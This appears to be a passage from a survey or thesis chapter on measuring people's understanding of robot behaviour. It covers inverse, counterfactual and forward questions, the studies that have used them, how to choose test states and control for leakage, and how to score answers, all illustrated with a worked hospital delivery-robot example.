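Psychologists have studied the same two directions in everyday judgement, calling a judgement from cause to effect predictive and one from effect to cause diagnostic. In *Causal Asymmetry in Inductive Judgments*, Fernbach and Darlow use the example of a drug-addicted mother and her newborn baby. A person may know that the mother is addicted and judge how likely it is that the baby is too, or know that the baby is addicted and judge how likely it is that the mother is. Fernbach and Darlow calculated what both judgements should be with a causal Bayesian network, a model that records which things cause which and how strongly.

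Forgetting other possible causes of a robot's action makes predictive judgements too low and diagnostic judgements too high. Suppose a robot's camera misses some people, so that a person in the path makes the robot stop with probability 0.7. Other causes, such as closed doors, would stop it with probability 0.4 on their own, and there is a person in the path on 40% of trips. The predictive probability, that the robot stops when a person is there, is 1 − (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.82. The diagnostic probability, that a person is there when the robot has stopped, is (0.4 × 0.82) / (0.4 × 0.82 + 0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.58. Someone who ignored the other causes would answer 0.70 to the predictive question and 1.00 to the diagnostic one.

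In *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning*, Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2010) report three studies in which people neglected alternative causes when they reasoned from cause to effect but not when they reasoned from effect to cause. This is a weakness in prediction, which many psychologists had assumed comes more naturally to people than diagnosis. Medical professionals reasoned about psychopathology, one group of undergraduates about goals and actions, and another about how causes pass from one thing to the next. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that putting a problem in diagnostic form can reduce the bias. They published further comparisons of predictive and diagnostic judgements in 2011.

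The result only partly supports the prediction that people will do better on inverse questions about robots. A forward question that gives the complete state already includes everything that affects the action, so there is no alternative cause to forget. The bias could appear if the tester gave only part of the state, for example by asking how likely the robot is to stop if somebody is in its path. The participants were also using what they already knew about illness or human goals, not a machine's rule that they had just learned. Finally, thinking of other causes does not help if some of those causes are wrong, as the nurse's were.

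### Questions that resemble inverse questions

Several other tasks also start from something the robot did. They differ in what the person already knows and what they have to find.

| Task | What the person knows | What the person must find |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse question | The action | The state, or all the states, that could have led to it |
| Counterfactual question | The state and the action | A change that would alter the action, or the action after a change |
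| Inferring a goal | The surroundings and part of a movement | Where the movement is heading |
| Inferring a reward function | The surroundings and one or more whole movements | How the robot weighs one outcome against another |

A dialogue best shows how an inverse question differs from a counterfactual one. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) addresses questions of the form "Why A and not B?" In its example, a robot runs a memory exercise in which the user must repeat a sequence of symbols. After a wrong answer, the robot ends the task, and a caregiver asks why it did not repeat the sequence instead. The robot replies that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that it would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or lower. The paper formally defines an explanation as pairing each reason with a statement that contradicts it and that, if true, would have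 led to the alternative.

A counterfactual question about this robot would state that the frustration level was 0.8 and the robot ended the task, and ask what would have made it repeat the sequence. An inverse question would state only that the robot ended the task after a wrong answer, and ask what the frustration level could have been. Someone who had heard the explanation could answer both by knowing that the robot's behaviour changes between 0.7 and 0.8. The inverse question also requires them to assume that the robot would end the task at levels above 0.8, which the explanation does not mention.

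Counterfactual questions may be harder than forward ones. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) reports a test in which people answered each of two forward questions correctly 84.1% of the time, and a counterfactual question 75.0% of the time. Neither figure measures how well people would answer an inverse question, for which they would not have had the input at all.

People sometimes infer a hidden state on the way to a forward answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* gave participants a sample answer to imitate. In it, a language model has denied that Chinese is commonly spoken in Brazil, and the participant expects it to say yes to the same question about Portuguese. Another piece of sample reasoning in the instructions refers to what the model "believes" about a country's language. The participant works back from one answer to a supposed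 belief, then forward to the next answer, but the study scores only the predicted answer.

Inferring a robot's goal from its movement is like answering an inverse question, because both go from observed behaviour to something hidden. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) call a movement *legible* if an observer can tell the goal from it, and *predictable* if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Suppose the delivery robot is heading for the left-hand of two doors at the end of a hall. The direct route is predictable to someone who knows the destination. Swinging wide to the left at the start is less predictable but shows sooner which door the robot is heading for. Dragan and colleagues found in experiments that the two properties can conflict.

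In an inverse question, a robot's goal counts as part of its state only if the robot's next action depends on it. For a robot that visits many rooms, the current destination affects which way it turns, so a tester could include the destination in the state. The delivery robot's three features do not include a destination, so an observer could correctly guess that it is going to the operating theatre without learning anything about its battery.

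Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed a mathematical account of how people infer hidden causes of behaviour, including goals and beliefs. Planning goes from a goal to actions, and on their account people use Bayes' rule to reason from actions back to their causes. Their earlier paper, *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), assumes that an agent tends to act rationally within the limits of its surroundings. In a simple animated world, the model inferred an agent's goal from its behaviour, then predicted what the agent would do in a new situation or after an obstacle changed.

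A reward function can be inferred with the same kind of formula as the most likely state. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* uses P(θ | ξ) ∝ P(ξ | θ) P(θ), where ξ is a car's path and θ is the weights it puts on features such as speed and distance from other cars. The person can see the road and the other cars, and has to infer the weights, which stay the same from one situation to the next. Different weights can produce the same behaviour. On an empty motorway, for example, a cautious car and an aggressive one both hold their lane at the speed limit.

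*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) tested people on this kind of ambiguity, using 35 behaviours. Participants watched a short video in which somebody moved shapes about, for example a blue box out of a corner and then a red circle into it, and wrote down possible explanations. They then saw three videos of the same behaviour and tried again. The instructions told them to describe the general strategy or intention rather than exactly what had happened, so a correct answer would name a purpose that all three videos shared. To answer an inverse question, participants would instead need to name the particular facts that made the difference on one occasion.

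### Studies with robots

Studies that ask people for the state behind a robot's action appear to be rare. Rong and colleagues name forward simulation as one of the most prominent tasks for measuring objective understanding, and Love and colleagues also asked a forward question, about the imaginary Bob. Chandran Nair and others took another approach, asking people to put video clips of a robot's task back in order. This requires people to know the order of the robot's actions, but not why it took them.

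Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, came close to asking an inverse question in a setting where one would have been useful. Their robot patrolled patients' rooms in a rehabilitation unit and sent alerts to the staff's phones when it detected someone on the floor, someone standing alone or a closed door that should have been open. Thirty-one nurses and nursing assistants answered six multiple-choice questions about the robot. One was a forward question about what it would do after a closed-door alarm. Two others were about how it detects a standing person and how it detects a closed door.

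These two questions are about the robot's senses rather than the state behind a particular alert, but a person needs to know how the robot senses things to work out that state. One answer option was that the robot reports a closed door if it finds no path into the room. If so, a trolley across the doorway would set off the same alert as a closed door. Staff had to deal with such cases in their work because the app asked them to mark each alert as true or false.

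False alerts also make it unclear what counts as the state. The policy acts on what the robot has detected, so the state behind the alert is "door detected as closed", even if the door is open. Participants may describe the room ("the door was closed") or what the robot detected ("the robot thought the door was closed"), so the tester has to decide beforehand which answer is correct and word the question accordingly.

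*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) comes closer still, though it uses a software agent in a simulated world called Crafter instead of a robot. In an online randomised trial with 70 people, 37 received explanations and 33 did not. When the agent did something unexpected or undesirable, participants had to identify which features of its immediate surroundings had caused it. The main hypothesis was that explanations would help people recognise the causes of the agent's failures. The other hypotheses were that people who received explanations would be more satisfied with the agent, trust it more and find the task less demanding.

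Naming a cause of an action is easier than naming the states that lead to it. If a tester asked the nurse what had made the delivery robot go to charge, "the low battery" would be a true cause and would probably earn full marks. The same answer would be wrong if the tester asked in which states the robot goes to charge, because it omits the condition that the item is not urgent. A test of causes could detect her simplified rule only if it also offered "the item was not urgent" as an option and let people choose more than one.

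The hidden state can also be what the robot has learned. In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) consider a robot arm that learns how to put away dishes by showing a person two movements and asking which they prefer. What the arm has learned so far affects which movements it shows, so the person can try to infer the robot's knowledge from the question. They write the person's belief as P(*z* | the questions and answers so far), where *z* records what the robot expects to do and how unsure it is. In their example, the arm is certain that it should stack the dishes but unsure how high to carry them.

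An arm designed only to learn quickly might compare a low movement that ends with the dishes stacked and a high one that leaves them unstacked. The person wrongly concludes that the arm is unsure about stacking as well as height. They assume that it varies only what it is unsure about, when it is choosing whichever comparison will teach it most about height. The nurse in the operating theatres, by contrast, knew how the robot chose its actions but misjudged how common the states were.

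Habibian and colleagues tested their approach in simulations, online surveys and in-person studies. When the robot arm chose questions only to inform itself, people could tell no more about what it had learned than when it asked random questions. When it also took into account what people would infer from its questions, it learned just as quickly and people could better tell what it knew.

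## Choosing the states, the options and what people may see

The nurse's simplified rule is right in six of the eight states, so her score on a shorter test depends on which states the tester picks. If the tester asks only about routine items (states 3, 4, 7 and 8), she gets full marks, because her rule is wrong only for some urgent items.

### Which states to test

A tester who can ask only a few questions could choose the states that occur most often, those where a wrong prediction would do the most harm, or those where people with different misconceptions would give different answers.

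To compare these choices, suppose there is also a porter who thinks the robot always proceeds if it is carrying an urgent item. He is right about routine items, but wrong in states 1 and 5, where the robot waits for the person in its path.

| States tested | Nurse | Colleague | Porter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine items only (3, 4, 7, 8) | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Most common (5, 6, 7, 8) | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
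| Most harmful to get wrong (1, 2, 3) | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Misconceptions give different answers (1, 3) | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Using the frequencies given earlier, the most common states all have a full battery. Drawing questions at random in proportion to these frequencies estimates how often someone will be right on an ordinary day. The nurse would be right on 94% of trips and the colleague on 86%. But this is a poor way to find the nurse's error, because a test of ten such questions has a 54% chance of including none with both a low battery and an urgent item.

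To choose states by harm, someone has to judge what a wrong prediction could lead to. In states 1 and 2, the nurse might send for a second unit of blood because she thinks the robot has gone to charge. In state 3, the colleague expects the robot to stand still for the person in front of it, so he may step behind it just as it turns round.

To find misconceptions, the tester writes down each likely wrong rule, works out its answer in every state and keeps the states where the answers differ. States 1 and 3 are enough here. The robot waits in state 1 and charges in state 3. The nurse answers "charge" both times, the colleague answers "wait" both times, and the porter answers "proceed" and then "charge". Each scores one out of two, but each gives a different pair of answers. This method finds only the misconceptions the tester thought of. A small pilot in which people give reasons for their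 predictions, as Hoffman and colleagues recommend, can reveal others.

If the nurse answers correctly about state 4, which the robot explained to her, she may just be remembering the explanation. To rule this out, the tester can use a *new state*, one that appeared in neither the explanation nor the examples.

The options must let people give the answer they believe. If the nurse expects the robot to charge in state 1, but a forward question offers only "wait" and "proceed", she has to guess and will be right half the time. If the robot has only three actions, the tester can list them all. If it has dozens, the list should at least include the action that people with each likely misconception would expect.

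### How hard each question is

If everyone answers a question correctly, or nobody does, it can't show whether one explanation is better than another. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) proposes a way to estimate a question's difficulty before anyone takes the test.

The simulated robots cross small grids by whichever path earns the most reward. One robot delivers packages, and going through mud reduces its reward three times as much as an ordinary action does. Participants know which things affect the reward but not by how much, so they have to work out the weights from examples of the robot's behaviour.

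Suppose a participant sees this robot take two extra actions to avoid some mud. She can conclude that mud costs at least as much as two actions, but it could cost much more. Suppose she thinks every cost from 2 to 10 actions is equally likely, and must now predict what the robot will do in other places:

| Extra actions needed to avoid the mud | What the robot does | Costs that give the right prediction | Share of the costs she thinks possible |
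|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | goes round | 2 to 10 | 100% |
| 8 | drives through | 2 to 8 | 75% |
| 4 | drives through | 2 to 4 | 25% |

The last question is the hardest because most of the costs she has in mind would make the robot go round. Lee and colleagues' measure applies the same idea to several unknown weights at once:

1. Describe the set of weights that the learner could still believe after the lessons, and draw a sample from it.
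2. Find the robot's own path in the test layout.
3. Compare that path with alternatives. Some alternatives depart from it by one action and then continue as well as possible. Others are the paths that a learner would expect if she believed one of the sampled sets of weights.
4. Keep only the weights under which the robot's path is at least as good as every alternative.
5. Measure how much these weights overlap with the learner's set from step 1. The difficulty is 1 divided by the overlap.

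Each comparison in step 4 is an inequality, **w** · (**μ**(robot) − **μ**(alternative)) ≥ 0, where **w** is the list of weights and **μ** lists how many times each thing that affects the reward happens along a path. On the two-action detour, the robot takes two more actions than on the direct path and crosses mud one less time, so the inequality is 2*w*(action) − *w*(mud) ≥ 0. If each action has a weight of −1, the weight of mud must be −2 or lower.

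*Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) presented an earlier version of the measure, based only on how many weights would produce the robot's path. This version left out the learner's beliefs, so a path that fits many weights would count as easy even if the learner had already ruled most of them out.

For the 2022 study, Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people online and excluded four as outliers. Participants watched five or seven examples in each of three grid worlds, then predicted the robot's path through six new layouts. Abstract shapes and colours stood for objects such as mud, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about those objects. On average, people gave the best path in 86% of the easy layouts, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the hard ones. They were less confident about harder layouts.

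The measure clearly works, but it is uncertain whether modelling the learner's beliefs improved it. With the earlier version, the 2021 study of 162 people found accuracies of 89%, 68% and 36%, which are at least as far apart as those in the 2022 study. The two studies used different sets of layouts, so the figures don't show which version is better. The 2022 study also calculated difficulty by assuming that everyone had learned only whether each weight was positive or negative, rather than by measuring each person's beliefs.

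For half the participants, Lee and colleagues also used their model of the learner to choose examples that differed strongly from what the modelled learner would expect and so ruled out the most weights. For the other half, they used their earlier method, which considers only alternatives that depart from the robot's path by one action. The examples based on expectations led to worse results on easy layouts (83% against 90%, *p* = 0.002) and better results on hard ones (44% against 37%, *p* = 0.048), with no significant difference overall.

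Within each half, some participants saw examples that introduced the things affecting the reward gradually, and others did not. The results for the four groups suggest a narrower conclusion:

| How the examples were chosen | Introduced gradually | Easy layouts | Hard layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the learner's expectations | yes | 91% | 45% |
| By the learner's expectations | no | 75% | 42% |
| By the earlier method | yes | 88% | 35% |
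| By the earlier method | no | 91% | 39% |

All of the loss on easy layouts came from one group. Lee and colleagues suspect that surprising examples introduced too much at once. But in two of the three worlds, they had also given this group less informative examples at each step so that every group would see the same number, and this adjustment may also have caused the loss. The gain on hard layouts appeared in both groups, but it was small and only just significant.

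Choosing examples by the learner's expectations would have seemed harmful in a test with only easy layouts and helpful in a test with only hard ones. Testers should therefore choose a mix of difficulties that reflects what people will need to predict when they work with the robot, and report the results separately for each level of difficulty.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

A tester can also choose each question based on the person's previous answers. Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024) use this method in *PPS* (Personalized Policy Summarization) to work out what someone believes about a robot and then select examples to correct those beliefs.

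The software starts with a list of candidate policies, one of which is the robot's real policy. It assumes that the person answers a short quiz according to one of these policies. It then picks the forward question whose answer should leave the least uncertainty about which policy the person is using. It measures this uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 bits when only one candidate is possible and 2 bits when four are equally likely.

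Suppose the candidates for the delivery robot are its real policy and the rules held by the nurse, the colleague and the porter, all equally likely. A question about state 8 is useless because all four rules give "proceed", which leaves the uncertainty at 2 bits. A question about state 3 separates only the colleague's rule from the rest, leaving 1.19 bits on average. State 1 is the best choice, leaving 0.5 bits on average, because "charge" identifies the nurse's rule, "proceed" identifies the porter's, and "wait" leaves two candidates. If the person says "wait", a second question about state 3 separates the real policy from the colleague's rule.

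People make slips and change their minds, so the software does not rely on a single quiz. After each quiz, it finds the candidate that best fits the answers. With the settings Qian and colleagues chose, their formula reduces to multiplying every candidate's previous probability by two-thirds, then adding one-third to the best-fitting candidate's probability. If the software starts with 24 equally likely candidates, one that fits best in three quizzes in a row goes from about 4% to 72%.

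Qian and colleagues considered asking people directly what they believed, but decided against it because people often can't put their beliefs about a robot into words, and such descriptions are hard to turn into probabilities.

In the first test, 33 people answered the questions online. One simulated robot navigated a room to reach a charging station, and another carried out rescue tasks in a city. Participants read a description of the robot's goals, such as the order in which it would do the rescue tasks, and then answered three quizzes of four questions each. The software had no information about which description each participant had read.

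| Task | Candidate policies | Average correct answers out of 12 | Software found the described policy | Software found a very similar one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 24 | 9.09 | 12 of 33 people | 7 of 33 |
| Navigation | 32 | 5.97 | 2 of 33 people | 12 of 33 |

Careful selection of states matters because the very similar policies gave the same action as the described policy in about 96% of them. Twelve questions chosen at random would have only a 35% to 40% chance of including a state where the policies differed.

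These results don't show how often the software was wrong about what people believed. It was scored on whether it identified the policy in the description, but participants who answered only half the navigation questions correctly may not have believed that policy. The software may sometimes have correctly inferred a mistaken belief, which would still count as a failure.

The answer options may also have been too specific. When the rescue robot has to go both north and east, it always goes east first, so someone who knows it is heading for the fire could still wrongly choose "north". An option such as "towards the fire" would avoid this, though it would test knowledge of the robot's goal instead of its next move.

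The method also assumes that the candidate policies can capture what people believe, a limitation Qian and colleagues acknowledge. If the nurse's rule were not among the candidates, the software would attribute some other rule to her.

In a second experiment, 30 students learned one policy for each robot and were then told that a software update might have changed its behaviour. Half of them saw examples of the new policy chosen to suit their quiz answers, and the other half saw examples chosen without using their answers. In a final test that involved putting the robot's goals in order, the personalised group scored 86% for navigation and 88% for rescue, compared with 71% and 77% for the other group. The personalised group also did better at predicting the robot's actions and choosing their own actions alongside it, but the paper shows these scores only in a chart. It calls the improvement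 on the goal questions significant but reports no statistical test, and each group had only 15 people.

The final test was separate from the adaptive quizzes. This matters because an adaptive quiz may give people different questions, and someone who gets harder ones can score lower despite knowing more.

### What people can see while they answer

Leakage, where an explanation gives away the answer, can spoil forward questions as well as inverse ones. Suppose a tester describes state 2 and asks what the robot will do. How much the answer shows depends on what else the person can see:

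| What the person can see | Example | What a correct answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of this decision | "I carried on because the item was urgent." | The person has read the explanation |
| The same explanation with the action hidden | "I … because the item was urgent." | The person can connect the reason with an action |
| An explanation of another decision | "I went to charge because my battery was low." | The person can extend the explanation to a new state |
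| No explanation | Only the description of state 2 | The person can remember, work out or guess the action |

In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal dealt with leakage by keeping the explained cases separate from the test cases. In their forward test, people studied explanations of some inputs, then predicted the model's output for others with no explanations shown.

Even if a tester hides the statement of the robot's action, the rest of the explanation may still reveal it. In *HiBRIDGE*, Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that talks with groups and decides whom to address and what kind of thing to say. One of their sample explanations states that the robot chose to address both people, and later that attention stayed "shared rather than going to just one person". If a tester hid only the first statement, participants could still learn from the second that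 the robot addressed both people.

The online study had 20 participants, who each did two tasks in random order. In one task, they watched four video clips that stopped just before the robot spoke, then read an explanation with the decision hidden. They predicted whether the robot would address one person or the group, and what kind of remark it would make. In the other task, they made the same predictions for four clips without an explanation.

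The explanations were either "flat", treating the decision as a single choice, or "hierarchical", going through it in stages, such as deciding whether to start a topic or respond to one. Nigro and colleagues expected people to predict better with an explanation than without, and better with a hierarchical one than with a flat one. They found no significant difference in accuracy between the three conditions and describe it as comparable, but don't give the scores in the text.

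In the task without explanations, participants saw a hierarchical and a flat explanation after each prediction and chose the one that better matched the robot's behaviour. Out of 80 choices, they picked the hierarchical explanation 45 times, the flat one 23 times, both seven times and neither five times. The preference for hierarchical explanations was significant, even though neither form had made the robot's decisions easier to infer.

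Surprisingly, people did no better when they could see the reasons for a decision. Nigro and colleagues suggest that the task was hard because several responses would have been reasonable at once. The study was also small, with two clips per person for each form of explanation. The two prediction tasks used different clips, so an uneven split of difficult ones could have hidden a benefit. Participants had already seen explanations of six other clips in an earlier task, and may have applied some of what they learned to the clips without explanations.

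In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 participants saw a yes/no question and a language model's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question. In a second phase, they could also see the model's explanation of its first answer while making their predictions. Accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Even with 700 independent answers in each phase, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

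The researchers wrote the follow-up questions in seven ways, which affected accuracy far more than the explanations did:

| Kind of follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes "all" to "some", or similar | 82% | 84% |
| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changes an assumption in the question | 36% | 40% |
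| Written by a language model (three models) | 46% to 58% | 47% to 58% |

Many follow-ups were so close to the original question that people could predict the same answer again, so an explanation could add little. When the question changed an assumption, people did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, with or without an explanation.

Participants' written reasons suggest when explanations did and didn't help. One explanation mentioned that eligible American pupils get free or cheaper school lunches, and a participant used this to work out that few pupils are guaranteed lunch. Another compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred from this that the model would judge police work dangerous. The researchers use the second case to show how a plausible detail can mislead.

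The same study also used language models as judges to predict the answers. Explanations improved accuracy by about 30 percentage points for the weaker judge, about 15 for the stronger judge and two for people. The judges apparently could decline to guess, so some of their gain may come from answering more often. Their yes/no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. A tester who tried out an explanation on a language model could therefore greatly overestimate how much it would help people.

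### Pre-tests and comparison groups

A pre-test shows what people could predict before the explanation. If it uses different states from the final test, the two sets must be equally difficult for people with each misconception. Suppose the tester asks about states 1 and 3 before the explanation and states 2 and 4 afterwards. If nobody learned anything, the nurse and the colleague would each score one out of two both times, but the porter would go from one to two because his rule happens to be right in states 2 and 4. The tester could give half the participants the two sets in the opposite order, so that differences in difficulty cancel out in the group average.

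Asking the same questions twice avoids this problem but gives people a second chance to think. In the study of language models' explanations, participants could revise their predictions after reading the explanation. The comparison did not include people who answered twice without reading an explanation, so it can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of answering again.

Questions can also teach. In the experiment with personalised examples, participants weren't told whether their quiz answers were correct, but they still rated the questions 5.27 out of 7 for importance to learning. Qian and colleagues gave the quizzes to both groups, so the difference between the groups can't be because only one of them answered questions.

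A group that receives no explanation shows how much people can predict from common sense and the wording of the questions. In the study of the ARI robot, this group did better than chance. Neither Qian and colleagues' experiment nor the 2022 study by Lee and colleagues had such a group, because both compared ways of choosing examples. These two experiments show whether one set of examples taught people more than another, but not how much people learned from either.

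People who receive an explanation have more information and more to read than people who don't. A study can therefore give a third group the same information in another form. For example, the robot could tell one group, "When my battery is low, I go to charge unless the item is urgent." Another group could see a table showing whether it charges in each of the four low-battery states. A difference between these two groups would show that the form matters. If both did equally well and better than people with no explanation, the information itself would be the more likely cause of the improvement.

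Making the information equal is harder with examples of behaviour. In the 2022 study, all groups saw the same number of examples, and by the end the examples had narrowed down the possible weights equally far, so a perfect reasoner would have learned the same amount from each set. Real people may not, as Lee and colleagues found in 2021. They gave three groups the same number of examples but varied how much a perfect reasoner could learn from them. People who saw the most informative examples predicted 61% of paths correctly, compared with 65% and 67% for the other two groups. The difference was not significant, but they also gave their examples the lowest ratings for informativeness.

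How the examples were presented also affected people's predictions. In another part of the 2021 study, some people saw examples with little visual clutter, each similar to the one before so that the relevant change stood out. Others saw cluttered examples that varied more. On hard layouts, the first group predicted 45% of paths correctly and the second 31%. A tester who compares a written explanation with examples therefore needs to present the examples clearly, or the explanation may do better only because the examples were hard to follow.

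## Scoring the answers

The simplest score is the share of questions a person answers correctly. The nurse gets 75% on the eight forward questions about the delivery robot. To judge that figure, a tester needs the *chance level*, the score expected from blind guessing. A question with *k* options has a chance level of 1/*k*, or 33% for the robot's three actions.

People can score well by guessing, especially on short tests. Someone who guesses at random has an 11% chance of getting at least three of four such questions right, but only a 2% chance of getting at least six of eight.

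People can also beat the chance level without understanding much. Someone who has noticed that the robot is usually moving might answer "proceed" every time. This scores 38% if the tester asks about each state once, and 52% if the tester draws states in proportion to how often they occur. The tester should also work out the highest score a person could get by giving the same answer every time.

### Correcting for guesses

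Examiners have long tried to remove lucky answers with a *correction for guessing*:

Corrected score = R − W/(*k* − 1)

The corrected score is R − W/(*k* − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and *k* the number of options per question. The formula assumes that a person either knows the answer or guesses at random. With three options, random guessing produces on average two wrong answers for every right one, so the formula subtracts one right answer for every two wrong ones, and someone who guesses every answer scores zero on average. Skipped questions count as neither right nor wrong.

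The nurse has six right answers and two wrong ones, so her corrected score is 6 − 2/2 = 5. This treats her as having known five answers and guessed the other three, but she applied her simplified rule to all eight questions and didn't guess. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, 2023) reviewed 21 ways of marking multiple-choice questions and raised this objection to the two-option version of the formula. Wrong answers can also come from partial knowledge, or from slips by people who know the answer.

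The formula doesn't remove every gain from guessing either. Someone who knows only that the robot never goes to charge with a full battery can rule out "charge" in states 5 to 8 and guess between the other two actions. On average, they get two answers right and two wrong, for a corrected score of 1. Frary (2025), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, a teaching module from 1988, calls the formula's usual name a "severe misnomer" because the corrected score does not estimate what people would have scored without guessing.

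If everyone answers all *N* questions, the correction doesn't change any comparison, because W is then *N* − R and the corrected score, (*k*R − *N*)/(*k* − 1), rises in a straight line with R. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026) illustrated this in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail* with simulated five-option exams. They compared the share correct, the corrected score, and right answers minus wrong ones. All three methods passed the same candidates when their pass marks (60%, 50% and 20% respectively) represented the same level of knowledge.

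### The value of "I don't know"

The choice of marks matters more when people can decline to answer. The study of the ARI robot gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. With three actions to choose from, a blind guess scores 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 on average, so the scheme rewards caution as well as knowledge. If a wrong answer scored −1/2 instead, a blind guess would average 1/3 − (2/3 × 1/2) = 0, the same as "I don't know".

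Suppose that in each of two groups of 30 people, 12 know the answer to a question and 18 have no idea. In one group, the 18 all guess, and six of them are right. In the other, all 18 choose "I don't know".

| Marks | Group that guesses | Group that declines |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 60% | 40% |
| 1, 0 and −1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1, 0 and −1/2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The group that guesses has the higher share correct, but under the full penalty the group that declines to answer scores 0.20 higher. That gap is as large as the largest gap between conditions in the ARI study.

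The full penalty also discourages people with some knowledge from answering. If the penalty is *c*, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 33% for a penalty of 1/2. Someone who thinks "wait" has a 45% chance of being right knows more than a blind guesser, but would lose 0.10 points on average by answering under the full penalty. Under the half-point penalty, they would gain about 0.18.

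Subtracting a full point for a wrong answer makes guessing neutral if there are only two options. Kanzow and colleagues trace the scheme to a 1920 proposal for such questions. Examiners later applied it to questions with more options. With five options, a blind guess loses 0.6 points on average.

People differ in how readily they guess. *Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results*, a meta-analysis, cites many studies in which people more willing to take risks guessed more often. In *Evidence of gender bias in True-False-Abstain medical examinations*, which pooled 15 exams, women abstained 3% more often than men and gave 3% fewer correct answers, with no significant difference in wrong answers. The researchers picked these exams for their large gender differences, so the typical effect may be smaller. In *Impact of unanswered questions on examinees' latent traits*,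 three-quarters of examinees had less than a 20% probability of skipping a question, but one in ten had a probability above 40%.

Someone who declines to answer may still know something. Frary cites several studies in which people went back to questions they had skipped and did better than chance, although he lists one that found no such advantage. He recommends telling people which way of answering will give them the best score. This matters in robot studies too, where participants may not know how the tester will score "I don't know".

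Researchers disagree about the best scheme. Kanzow and colleagues recommend one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. According to the Paris School of Economics' *Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, that scheme is efficient only for tests of more than about 80 questions, because it encourages guesses that add noise. Penalties reduce the noise, but in the paper's simulations both schemes gave skipped questions poorly chosen scores, and tests using them needed about 30% more questions on average to measure ability as accurately as tests using an efficient scheme.

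Another option is elimination testing, in which people mark the answers they believe are wrong. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* compared it with penalties for wrong answers and found that it did not raise average grades. For the delivery robot, someone who knows only that a full battery rules out charging could show this by eliminating that answer. In a short test, it is simpler to make everyone answer and then ask how sure they are.

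### Sets of states

When an inverse question asks for every state that leads to an action, an answer can be partly right. Three measures describe how:

- *Precision* is the share of the named states that are correct.
- *Recall* is the share of the correct states that the person named.
- *Overlap* is the number of correct states named, divided by the number of states that are either named or correct.

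The nurse's answer about charging includes both correct states and two wrong ones, so her precision is 50% and her recall 100%.

| Question | Person | States named | Correct states | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | Nurse | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Charge | Colleague | none | 3, 4 | undefined | 0% | 0% |
| Wait | Nurse | 5, 7 | 1, 5, 7 | 100% | 67% | 67% |
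| Wait | Colleague | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 1, 5, 7 | 75% | 100% | 75% |

High recall with low precision means a person's rule for an action is too broad, as the nurse's is for charging. Low recall with high precision means the rule is too narrow. The nurse and her colleague both got six forward questions right, but their precision and recall show that they misunderstand the robot in different ways.

Either measure alone is easy to cheat. Someone who ticks all eight states for "charge" has 100% recall. Scoring each state as a separate yes/no question is no safer, because someone who ticks nothing is right about the six states that do not lead to charging, which is the same score as the nurse's. Overlap gives that person 0% and the nurse 50%. Guessing also produces some overlap. Tossing a coin for each state gives an average of 21% for "charge" and 29% for "wait", while ticking every state gives 25%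 and 38%.

The tester can also weight the states by how often they occur. The robot has a low battery on 20% of trips and goes to charge on 14%, so the nurse's weighted precision for "charge" is 70%. Weighting gives a better estimate of how often she will be wrong on the ward, but it makes her error about urgent items look smaller.

Many researchers combine precision (P) and recall (R) into the *F1 score*, 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.67 for the nurse's answer about charging. Das and Chernova (2021), in *Semantic-Based Explainable AI*, used it in a study of a simulated household robot that failed to pick things up. Their 90 participants looked at images of the failures and could select several causes for each. Das and Chernova scored most answers by F1, but used recall when two causes acted together because they considered missed causes more important there. With recall alone, anyone who selected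 every cause on the list would have received full marks.

A single score can also hide what kind of error someone made. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) object to ranking question-answering systems by one score that merges answer quality with explanation quality. The same objection applies to scoring people's answers, since an F1 of 0.67 could come from a rule that is too broad or one that is too narrow.

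### Whole paths

A tester can score a predicted path by counting the steps that match the robot's, or by calculating its regret, the reward lost by following it. The two measures can rank people in opposite orders.

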